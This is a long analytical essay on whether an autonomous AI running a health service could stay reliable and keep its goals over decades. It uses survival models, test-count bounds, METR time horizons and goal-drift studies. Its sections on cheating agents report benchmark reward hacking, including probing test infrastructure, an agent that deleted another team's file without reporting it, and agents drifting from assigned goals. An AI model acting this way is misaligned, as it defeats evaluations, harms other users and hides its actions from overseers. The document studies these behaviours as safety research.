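Errors may also share a cause. A commenter in the 2012 discussion argued that errors from a flaw in an AI's design cannot be independent, because the flaw either exists and spoils rewrites with some frequency or does not exist and spoils none. If rewrites 3, 4, 5 and 7 go wrong, the flaw must be there. Ten clean rewrites make the flaw less likely, at least if it would show up often.

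Suppose the flaw exists with probability q, and that a flawed system fails on each decision with probability f. A sound system never fails. The survival probability is then

S(n) = (1 − q) + q(1 − f)^n

As the number of decisions n grows, the last term vanishes and the probability of survival approaches 1 − q, so the long-run risk is q rather than 1.

The health AI's error rate of one in a million could come from such a flaw. Suppose there is a 1% chance that its designers trained it on faulty data about drug resistance, and that it fails once in 10,000 decisions with this flaw and never without it. Its first decision still has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. After a year, however, a flawed system has almost certainly failed, so the survival probability is 99%, not 69%. The table compares this model with a constant hazard and two falling ones. All four systems have about a 0.1% risk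 of failing on their first day.

| Model | One year | Ten years | A century | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard of 0.1% a day | 69% | 2.6% | practically zero | 0 |
| Hazard of 0.1% ÷ d on day d | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 0 |
| Hazard of 0.1% ÷ d² on day d | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Hidden flaw with a 1% chance of existing | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The hidden flaw is another case of a falling hazard. No individual system becomes safer with time, but the flawed ones drop out, so the longer a system has run, the more reason an observer has to think it is sound.

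This is a strong reply to the claim of near certainty, but it works only if the flaw accounts for all of the risk. Suppose the flaw accounts for 99% of the risk on the first decision, and the remaining 1% is an independent chance of failure of one in 100 million on every decision. The AI then has a 95% chance of surviving ten years and a 69% chance of surviving a century, and in the long run it is certain to fail. Yudkowsky's critics therefore have to show both that errors have common causes and that any remaining risk is zero or too small to matter over the period in question.

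Common causes also make some things worse. A thousand copies of the health AI would all have the faulty data. The chance that anything ever goes wrong would hardly rise, since it was always about 1%, but the copies could all ruin their countries' antibiotics in the same year. (Whether later versions would find and repair an early flaw is a separate dispute.)

The model simplifies by dividing systems cleanly into sound and flawed. A flaw may show only in a situation the AI has never met, such as a new kind of epidemic. If new situations keep arising, and each can expose a different flaw, these hidden flaws will look from outside like a fresh chance of failure every year.

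### What a clean record shows

Somebody watching the health AI does not know its error rate or whether it has a hidden flaw. They know only how many decisions have gone well. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for this situation, which treats every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. The chance of n clean decisions, averaged over all those rates, is 1/(n+1). Dividing the chance of n + m clean decisions by the chance of n gives the chance that m more will go well:

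(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After one clean year, the health AI has a 50% chance of another clean year, a 9% chance of ten more, and a 1% chance of 100 more. An observer would need to see about 99 clean years to be 99% confident that the next will be clean. Very roughly, a system that has run cleanly for some period has an even chance of doing so for the same length of time again.

By Laplace's rule, the chance of failing on the next decision after n clean ones is 1/(n+2). This chance falls so slowly that failure is eventually certain. The hidden-flaw model leaves some chance of never failing, because it initially assigns some weight to an error rate of exactly zero. Under Laplace's rule, all rates from 0 to 1 start out equally likely, so a rate of exactly zero has no weight. Nobody can tell from a finite run whether the rate is zero or merely tiny, so however long the record grows, a person's belief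 about running for ever still depends on the starting assumption.

The starting assumption also affects ordinary forecasts. An alternative, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to rates near 0 and near 1. After the same clean year, it gives a 71% chance of another, a 30% chance of ten more and a 10% chance of a hundred more. Neither set of figures is very reliable for periods much longer than the record.

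A clean record is good evidence against large error rates. A system that fails once in 100,000 decisions has only a 2.6% chance of a clean first year. But the chance is 69% for a system that fails once in a million decisions and 96% for one that fails once in ten million. A clean year hardly distinguishes the last two, though their half-lives are under two years and nineteen years.

How much we can learn about a hidden flaw from a clean record depends on how often the flaw does harm. The faulty data in the example cause a failure every ten days on average, so 100 days without a failure lower the chance that the flaw exists from 1% to about one in two million. If the flaw instead caused one failure per 100 million decisions, the same 100 days would leave the chance at almost exactly 1%.

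All this assumes that the record and the forecast cover the same system in the same conditions. If the health AI rewrites itself in June, its failure-free record from the spring is partly the record of a different program. The record must also show failures when they happen. An observer can count ruined antibiotics, but an AI whose goals became corrupt last month may not have done anything visibly wrong yet.

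### The martingale proposal

Jacob, a participant in the 2013 discussion, thought there were ways other than logical proof to keep risk bounded over a very long run. Jacob suggested a martingale, a quantity that changes at random but whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. If each chance of a step towards failure comes with a matching chance of a step away from it, the system can face uncertainty at every step and still have a good chance of never failing.

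Another participant, Benja, worked out a version of this. Imagine a civilisation that controls some share of the universe's resources, between 0 and 1. If the share ever reaches 0, it stays there and the civilisation is finished. Suppose the civilisation finds a strategy under which its expected share never goes down. Because the share can't exceed 1, its expected value can't exceed the probability that it is above 0. So the probability of still having something, at any later time, is at least the present share. A civilisation that starts with 90% of the resources has at least a 90% chance of lasting for ever. For an AI, some measure of its quality would replace the share of resources, and it would reach 0 exactly when there is a catastrophe. (Strictly, a quantity that tends not to fall is a submartingale. Jacob's word, supermartingale, fits if one measures failure instead of success.)

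Benja then objected that this mostly restates the problem. Saying that quality never falls on average is close to saying that the AI has a positive chance of never failing, which was already the goal, and it doesn't explain how to build such an AI.

Suppose the health AI starts with a quality of 0.9, and each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of sending the quality to 0. To keep the average from falling, each success must raise the quality by about one part in a million. After about 105 days the quality reaches 1, the maximum, so the condition fails on the next decision. If the quality starts at 0.5, the AI lasts 693 days, which is the half-life from the constant-rate model. An AI with a constant hazard can't satisfy Benja's condition forever, so an AI that keeps meeting it must have a hazard that falls fast enough.

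Jacob answered that a rephrasing can still be useful if it suggests what to try. An AI might take a risk only when it expects to learn something that reduces future risks by at least as much. One could combine the danger to humanity and the AI's ignorance about the world and about what people want in a single measure, and forbid any action expected to increase it. For the health AI, that might mean allowing a new antibiotic policy in one district first, where the value of the information outweighs the danger.

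A participant working on the proof approach could not see where the basic statistical guarantees would come from. Ordinary testing assumes that test cases resemble future cases, and every change of context breaks that assumption. Someone correctly replied that not all statistical tests require independent, identically distributed data.

The test that Wu and colleagues use is an example, and it relies on a martingale-like quantity. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the new version will beat the old one. If the new version is no better, the stake can't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most one in 40, or 2.5%. If the stake reaches 40, the AI may adopt the change. The tester can look at the results as often as they like, and the observations do not have to be independent. But the bet must still be on the right quantity. If a new version scores higher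 on this year's cases, the test does not guarantee that it will do better in a different epidemic. The test supplies some of what Benja found missing, but only for a score that people can measure and for conditions that do not change without notice.

### Which model fits a given system

1. Count the steps that the system can't avoid. The health AI could limit its risk from rewrites by stopping them, but its decisions go on for as long as it governs.
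2. List the sources of fresh risk at every step, such as hardware faults, unfamiliar situations and checks that are only approximate. Use a constant rate for whatever remains on the list, and work out the half-life from that rate alone, even if it is a small part of today's risk.
3. If somebody says that the rate will fall, ask what makes it fall and whether that cause will still operate when nobody outside can help. Then add up the hazards over the actual operating period. The finite-sum condition matters only for a run with no end.
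4. Ask whether one flaw could explain most of the expected errors. If so, treat the chance of that flaw as a single risk, and add the fresh risk that a sound system would still have.
5. Compare the length of the clean record with the length of the run ahead, and throw out any part of the record that an earlier version earned or that comes from easier conditions.
6. If the evidence does not decide between two models, calculate both. For the health AI over ten years, that would mean reporting a survival probability of 2.6% under one and 99% under the other, along with whatever evidence might tell them apart.

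## Estimating the error rate from tests and performance records

A government thinking of handing its health service to a real AI would have to measure the system's error rate rather than assume it was one in a million. It could use tests before launch or the system's record in service, and it might also look at what researchers have found in other AI agents. Very low rates are hard to measure, for reasons that safety engineers worked out decades before there were AI agents to test.

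### What a clean test can establish

Suppose testers give the AI n trial decisions and none of them causes a failure. The true error rate need not be zero, so the testers look for the highest rate that is still believable. If the rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is about e^(−pn). By convention, testers reject any rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, the upper bound is

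p < 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3/n. At that confidence level, 300 trials without an error rule out rates above about 1%, and ruling out rates above one in a million takes 3 million. The 95% describes the method, which sets the bound too low at most one time in twenty. If all error rates are treated as equally likely beforehand, as Laplace did, the bound can also be read as having a 95% probability of being above the true rate, because that calculation gives almost the same answer.

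The health AI's budget for a century of operation is 2.75 failures in ten billion decisions. By the rule of three, showing at 95% confidence that it meets this budget takes about 11 billion trials without a failure, or 30,000 years of testing at 1,000 decisions a day. For any operating period, showing 99% survival at 95% confidence takes a failure-free test about 300 times as long as that period.

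Passing this test is also harder than meeting the budget. A system whose error rate exactly met the century budget would get through 11 billion trials without a failure only 5% of the time. For an even chance of passing, its error rate would have to be more than four times lower than the budget allows, and for a 95% chance, nearly 60 times lower. A single failure raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the testers would have to make the whole test 58% longer, with no second failure, to establish the original bound.

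A million copies of the health AI, each working at its ordinary pace, would make 11 billion decisions in eleven days instead of thirty thousand years. But the rule of three assumes that the trials are representative, and running them faster doesn't make them so. The simulated country would have to respond to a bad antibiotic policy as a real one would, including by producing bacteria that nobody has yet seen. If the million copies all worked through the same 10,000 cases, they would mostly be repeating the same tests. Someone would also have to recognise an irrecoverable failure, which is difficult because antibiotic resistance may take years to show.

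Splitting the error rate into parts does not by itself reduce the number of trials testers need. Suppose 1% of decisions contain a slip, and one slip in 10,000 does irreparable harm, which makes one failure per million decisions. To show that no more than one slip in 10,000 does irreparable harm, testers need to observe 30,000 slips without any such harm. At a slip rate of 1%, that takes 3 million decisions, the same number the rule of three requires for bounding the failure rate directly. Testers do save trials if they can cause slips deliberately, much as engineers inject faults into a circuit, but the artificial slips have to resemble the natural ones.

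The same rule applies to a system's record in service. After a first year without errors, the upper bound on the health AI's error rate is about one in 122,000, eight times the true rate. The government could state with 95% confidence only that the system's half-life is more than 84 days.

### Aviation's billion hours

Regulators derived aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours from past accident rates. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these. To keep new designs from doing worse, regulators allowed all the systems on an aircraft together one catastrophe in 10 million hours. They assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred separate ways to fail catastrophically, which left one in a billion hours for each.

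In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to demonstrate such a figure. In their example, a program is allowed to fail on one in a billion ten-hour flights. Engineers testing a single copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

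Butler and Finelli also examined ways around this problem. Engineers can fix faults as testing reveals them and extrapolate the falling failure rate, but at these failure rates the tests are still impossibly long. Alternatively, several teams can write the same program separately and let the versions vote, so that an accident requires several versions to fail together. If the versions fail independently, the calculated failure rate is very low, but showing that they do takes as much testing as before.

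Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Copies of a single AI have much more in common than programs by different students, so a committee of copies probably gives weaker protection against error than a committee of separately written programs.

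Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. As under Laplace's rule, a failure-free run alone justifies only about an even chance of another run as long. Anyone who is confident of a billion failure-free hours after a few thousand hours of testing must therefore be relying almost entirely on other evidence, such as the record of earlier products or the care taken in development. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining several kinds of evidence could raise the reliability that engineers can justify, but not nearly to a billion hours.

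A machine may be as reliable as the century budget requires even if nobody can show it beforehand. Airliners are an encouraging example. Fly-by-wire fleets have since flown hundreds of millions of hours, and software faults have brought down very few aircraft, although nobody ever proved a failure rate for the software. Regulators require stricter development methods where a failure would be worse, and designers add backups. After an accident, investigators find the fault and airlines fix every aircraft of that type. An AI that nobody outside can correct could have strict development methods and backups, but nobody outside could fix it after a failure.

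### How METR measures agents

Nobody has measured how often AI agents cause irrecoverable failures per decision. METR's time horizons are the best measurements of how their reliability changes with the length of the work. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them on self-contained tasks, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. An AI agent then tries each task several times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate against task length, and the length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

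A METR researcher's note on the method gives the formula for the horizon at any success rate s:

T(s) = h × (1/s − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At 80% success the bracketed term equals 1/4, so an agent with β equal to 1 has an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon.

By early 2026 the best agents succeeded at nearly all of the tasks, which left little data for estimating the task length at which their success rate would drop to half. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts that length at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from that February, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or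 more and none takes more than 30 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that take people much longer, and some that need judgement. Its full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on tasks a computer can check is still exponential, but the models did worse on judgement. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though they now rate the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline, up from clearly inadequate a year earlier.

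The trend in these figures is more certain than the figures themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another. The doubling time may be enough to forecast progress, but judging whether a particular system is reliable enough to run a health service requires knowing its actual horizon.

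METR does not report a 99% horizon. It explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and that broken tasks and choices of method would affect the result much more than at lower success rates. By the rule of three, showing that an agent fails less than 1% of the time at one task length takes 300 different tasks of that length without a failure, which is more tasks than METR's January suite has at all lengths combined. If design mistakes make 2% of the tasks impossible, a flawless agent will score 98% and appear to have no 99% horizon.

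Running the same task many times does not solve this problem. METR found that an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A tenth attempt at a task that the agent always passes provides hardly any new information about other tasks.

### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

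Someone who needs a 99% figure therefore has to extrapolate, and the answer depends on the curve they use. The simplest curve assumes a constant error rate, as Ord did for AI agents in 2025. He drew curves of this kind over METR's data for six agents and found that they fitted about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, a constant rate predicted an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. METR had measured horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, and Ord thought the difference was within the noise.

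People did not fit the model. They succeeded at about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would leave them succeeding at about 6% of the tasks lasting twelve hours, but they succeeded at more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that a mixture of people with different abilities would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant failure rate, because the weaker ones fail early and the stronger ones are left. The hidden-flaw model of the health AI produces a falling hazard in the same way.

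In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which is the next simplest model of survival and lets the hazard change over time:

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale λ stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and the shape k determines how the hazard changes during the task. If k is 1, the hazard is constant, which gives the curve Ord used. The hazard falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1, as it does for an ageing machine.

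Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every AI model, which persuaded Ord in February to give up the constant rate. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. For AI agents, k clustered around 0.6 and barely changed as the models improved. Newer models had a lower hazard at every task length because λ changed, but their hazard did not fall any faster with length. For people, k was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an AI agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

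Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR's January suite can measure reliably. On the Weibull curve, its 99% horizon is the 50% horizon multiplied by (0.01005/0.693)^(1/k), where 0.01005 is −ln(0.99) and 0.693 is −ln(0.5). This multiplier is about 1/69 with a constant hazard (k = 1) and about 1/1,160 with k = 0.6. The table also applies METR's formula with two slopes. One is close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and the other is estimated from the rough horizons in the METR note for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours at 50% success and a little over one hour at 80%.

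| Curve | 99% horizon when the 50% horizon is 16 hours |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 14 minutes |
| METR's curve, β = 1 | 10 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 50 seconds |
| METR's curve, slope estimated for Opus 4.6 | roughly 20 seconds |

These curves nearly agree about the 50% horizon, where there is plenty of data, but differ about fortyfold at 99%. With the human value of k, the 99% horizon would be 0.6 seconds. People do many one-minute jobs more reliably than this implies, so the curve is probably wrong for such short tasks. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". When the METR researcher tested several curves on tasks left out of the fit, the Weibull predicted results about as well as METR's own curve.

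Much of the trouble comes from occasional failures on very easy tasks, which can change the estimates for day-long ones. METR's curve implies that an agent will almost never fail a one-minute task, but real agents sometimes do, and the curve has to flatten to fit those failures. The researcher changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this only improved its performance, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

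Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a further problem by letting the relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI agents follow any smooth curve. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult, and difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. The 14 minutes from the constant-rate model is in the middle of that range. If an agent is about as reliable on 2-minute tasks as on 30-minute ones, a tiny change in its measured success rate can move its 99% horizon from one end of the range to the other.

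### A hazard that falls too slowly

Even if the hazard falls as Hamilton found, an AI that runs without end is certain to fail eventually, because the hazard does not fall fast enough. On the Weibull curve, the cumulative hazard up to time t is (t/λ)^k, which grows without limit for any k above zero. With k at 0.6, the hazard is proportional to 1/t^0.4, which falls even more slowly than 1/t.

Suppose the health AI again has a 0.1% risk on its first day, and the risk then follows a Weibull curve. At k = 0.6, the AI has practically no chance of lasting a million years, but its chance of lasting shorter periods is much better than before.

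| Shape | One year | Ten years | A century | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (constant) | 69% | 2.6% | practically zero | 693 days |
| k = 0.6 (AI agents) | 97% | 87% | 58% | about 150 years |
| k = 0.37 (people) | 99% | 98% | 95% | about 130,000 years |

The table is an exercise, not a forecast. Hamilton's curve compares tasks of different lengths, so it is open to Zhao's objection that such comparisons cannot show whether the hazard falls during a single task. The apparent fall may come partly from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord noted of mixed groups. An agent that gets through the first ten minutes of an easy task will probably finish it because the task is easy. The health AI would benefit from a lower hazard only while it kept doing the same kind of work, and a new epidemic might put it back near the start of the curve.

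### How often agents cheat

Time horizons measure whether an agent can do a task. An agent that can do a task properly may still take an illegitimate shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan began publishing rates of reward hacking in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%.

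One agent in these tests had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it finished without filing a report. This has most of the features of an irrecoverable failure on a small scale, including the missing report. Counting completed tasks would be misleading here, since the agent did free up the space.

Most cheating does no lasting damage, so estimating p from a cheating rate requires knowing what share does. If an agent cheats 0.8% of the time, no more than one cheat in 8,000 can cause irreparable harm if the overall error rate is to stay at one in a million. To meet the century budget, no more than one in 29 million can. Nobody knows this share for any real system, and it would depend heavily on what the system controlled.

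Small tests also limit precision. Gray Swan runs every variant of a scenario five times, so each model goes through at least 125 runs. By the rule of three, a model that never cheated in 125 runs could still have a true cheating rate of up to 2.4%.

A measured cheating rate also depends on what the testers tell the agent and how hard they look for cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The audit found cheating in 37.1% of the successful runs under ordinary instructions, whereas earlier audits had found it in 0.3% or 3.4% of the records they examined. Telling the models not to cheat, listing what they must not do and threatening them with automatic failure cut the rate across all runs from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some of the stricter instructions, and the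 cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's infrastructure. These results leave open which rate a government should use for an AI that writes its own instructions.

### Between a test score and an error rate

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not running time, so a 16-hour time horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for 16 hours. Under METR's definition, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems also don't count as one long task, but as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

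This matters for the health AI because most of its 1,000 decisions a day are short tasks. Its survival depends mainly on its failure rate on such tasks, where the curves in the table above differ most. It also depends on how the decisions affect one another, as when a cut in one year's vaccine budget leads to a shortage of beds the next year. METR's long tasks test that kind of dependence better, since each fix in a complicated program can reveal a new problem, but they last days rather than decades.

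A failed METR task is usually just an unfinished program, so p could be close to zero even with a failure rate of 50% at 16 hours. But p could also be high if the successes include deletions like the one in the shared storage.

Finally, test conditions differ from use, and so far agents have mostly done worse in use. METR's tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, with clear specifications and results that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agents on the company's own research. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents completed without help 46% of the tasks lasting two to four hours.

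*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such in-house data with the METR trend, which implies an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the start of September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. The 26.7-hour figure is Naam's reconstruction from a general index of AI ability, not a METR measurement. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the real tasks were impossible, which would shorten the internal horizons however good the agents were. These agents are still far more capable than those of a year earlier. But even if the true gap were a tenth as large, setting p from a benchmark alone would be a serious risk.

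The in-house results also varied with the kind of work. Udinmwen reports that the agents handled 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding jobs on inference software, which runs finished models. A system's overall error rate averages over such different kinds of work, and one rare kind can account for nearly all of the errors. Suppose that 1% of the health AI's decisions concern new diseases, that it fails irrecoverably on one in 10,000 of these, and that it never fails on anything else. Its overall error rate is then one in a million, but a test that included no new diseases would find no failures, even over 11 billion decisions.

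## Estimating how far an AI's goals drift over time

A government would learn little about goal drift even from a test that included new diseases and every other kind of decision the health AI makes, because tests measure each decision separately and drift carries over from one decision to the next.

The survival formula treats each decision as independent of the others. If the AI misreads a table today, it may well read tomorrow's table correctly. But if today's work leaves it caring slightly more about saving money, it carries that change into tomorrow's decisions, and any further change adds to it. Changes that accumulate need a different calculation, which estimates how far the goals have moved instead of how often decisions fail.

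Suppose we could measure how the AI balances people's health against the cost of care. The distance is how far that balance has moved from the designers' setting, and the country would find the AI's goals unacceptable at a distance of 0.1. The 0.1 threshold is invented, like the AI's error rate. A real goal has many parts and nobody knows how to put it on a scale, but the arithmetic is similar for any measure on which changes add up.

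A day's change of 0.001 is a hundredth of the way to the limit. An inspector who compared each day's decisions with the previous day's would see almost no difference, even on the day the AI crossed the limit. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that goal drift in today's agents is harder to catch than plain errors or repeated actions, because it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible. The inspector would have to compare the AI with how it was on its first day, which requires a good record of its goals then.

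The calculations below count crossing the limit as failure, although the crossing itself harms nobody. An AI that makes 1,000 high-stakes decisions a day for the wrong purpose will probably do irreparable harm before long, and nobody outside can correct it.

### Random changes, steady bias and a pull back

Suppose the balance moves by a random amount every day, typically 0.001, and is as likely to move towards saving money as away from it. Many of these changes cancel out. The average of the squared distance grows by 0.001², or one millionth, each day, so after n days the typical distance is

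0.001 × √n

The average time for the AI to reach the limit is the limit squared, 0.01, divided by the daily variance of one millionth. That gives 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Half of such systems would reach the limit within about 21 years, and the average is higher because a few last much longer.

The chance of crossing is less than one in a million in the first year, about 20% within ten years, and 99% within a century. The hazard rate starts near zero, rises for some years, and then levels off at about one in 8,100 a day, or 4.4% a year. The hazard from a hidden flaw tends instead to be highest early on, so a clean first year is evidence that there isn't one. With random drift, practically every system has a clean first year, so it is almost no evidence about the next thirty.

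Suppose the balance also has a steady bias of 0.0001 a day towards saving money. This is a tenth of the size of a typical random change, but it never cancels out, so the bias alone moves the balance by 0.1 in 1,000 days. Its effect grows in proportion to time, while the effect of random changes grows with the square root of time. Each accounts for a distance of 0.01 on day 100, and after that the bias matters more. A system with both would typically cross the limit after about 1,000 days, give or take 300.

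The bias is also hard to detect early. Even if an observer could measure the balance exactly, their estimate of the average daily change would have an error of about 0.001/√n after n days. This error takes about 400 days to shrink to half the size of the bias, which is roughly what a statistician would want before ruling out chance. By then the bias has moved the AI 40% of the way.

In the most hopeful case, something pulls the goals back towards the start. Suppose that every day the balance returns 1% of the way to the designers' setting before the random change happens. The pull is tiny when the distance is small and gets stronger as the distance grows. After a few hundred days the random changes and the pull are in balance, and the typical distance stays at

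0.001 / √(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.007

This pull also limits the drift from the bias. The two balance where 1% of the distance equals the bias of 0.0001, which is at a distance of about 0.01, a tenth of the limit. A pull of only 0.1% a day would still contain the random changes, but it would balance the bias only at 0.1, which is the limit. To be useful, a pull has to be stronger than the bias divided by the limit.

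| Kind of drift | Typical distance after a year | Chance of reaching 0.1 in ten years | Chance of reaching 0.1 in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes of 0.001 a day | 0.019 | 20% | 99% |
| Steady bias of 0.0001 a day | 0.037 | certain (on day 1,000) | certain |
| Random changes with a 1% pull back | 0.007 | practically zero | practically zero |

An AI could meet the strict error budget for a century, 2.75 failures in ten billion decisions, and still have only about a 1% chance of keeping acceptable goals throughout the century if its goals changed at random. The error budget covers isolated mistakes but not drift.

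Even with the pull, the AI may eventually cross the limit, because a long run of random changes can go the same way. The limit is 14 times the typical distance, so if the daily changes follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the average wait is roughly 10^42 years. The AI is certain to cross the limit over an unlimited period, but for practical purposes it never will.

I would not take 10^42 literally, and neither should a designer.

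The figure depends heavily on how often very large changes happen, which nobody would have observed. If no daily change could exceed 0.001, the AI would never reach the limit, because the pull back at the limit is also 0.001 a day. If a sudden change of 0.1 happened one day in a million, the average time to reach the limit would fall to a million days, or about 2,700 years.

The pull might also stop working. If it has a one in 10,000 chance each day of stopping for good, it lasts 10,000 days on average. Random drift then takes about 10,000 more days to reach the limit, for a total of about 55 years. An AI that nobody outside can correct would have to supply the pull itself, so how long its goals stay within the limit would depend heavily on how well it can correct its own errors.

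### The Patriot clock

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery was there to stop such missiles but never engaged this one. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, traced the failure to a steady bias in how the battery's computer calculated time.

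The computer counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, then converted the count into a form with only 24 binary digits, which lost a little precision. The error was less than a ten-millionth of a second for each tenth counted, but the total grew in proportion to the system's running time. The calculated time was wrong by 0.0034 seconds after one hour, 0.0275 seconds after eight hours, and 0.34 seconds after 100 hours.

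The computer used the time to predict where a missile would appear next, and the radar then searched only a limited area around that point. A Scud flies at about 3,750 miles an hour, so an error of 0.34 seconds moved the search area by 687 metres. The system could no longer track a Scud once the area had shifted by half its size, or about 137 metres. That took about 20 hours of running, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

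Two weeks earlier, the Army had received Israeli data showing a shift of 20% after eight hours. At that rate, 2.5% an hour, the shift would reach 50% at the 20-hour limit, but GAO found that Army officials never used the data to calculate it. They assumed nobody ran a Patriot for that long, since its designers had expected it to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Until then, restarting the system every few hours would have reset the clock to zero.

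The Patriot's error was about as easy to deal with as drift can be. It grew at a constant rate, so one measurement was enough to predict the rest, and engineers could compare the calculated time with the true time. There is no equally obvious standard for checking an AI's goals, and a bias in them might change as the work changes. But AI designers could easily repeat the mistaken assumption about how long the system would run. A system that is safe for the period they had in mind may be unsafe when people leave it running five times as long.

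### Drift in trading and coding agents

Researchers have looked for drift in AI agents mostly by giving an agent a goal and then putting pressure on it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one version the goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Each simulated quarter the agent traded shares while emails from unhappy investors and news of successful rivals pushed it towards making profits, though no message told it outright to change its goal.

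The researchers compared the share of the budget that the agent put into suitable companies with the share in a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, gave a drift score of 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, all four models drifted over 30 quarters. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit and the pressure favoured the environment. Telling the agent to pursue its goal and ignore the other one nearly eliminated the drift.

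In a harder test, agents were told to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, drifted substantially after 16 quarters of profit-seeking. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal through more than 100,000 tokens. When agents lapsed, they more often failed to sell shares bought for profit than bought new shares that conflicted with their goal. A health AI with this fault might stop closing clinics but fail to reopen the ones it had closed.

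Arike and colleagues also tested whether the length of the record caused the drift. They replaced the profit-seeking phase with one message of equal length that repeated a single token, and most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's earlier messages with random strings, drift grew with the number of these messages. This suggests that agents copy the patterns in their own record, though most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

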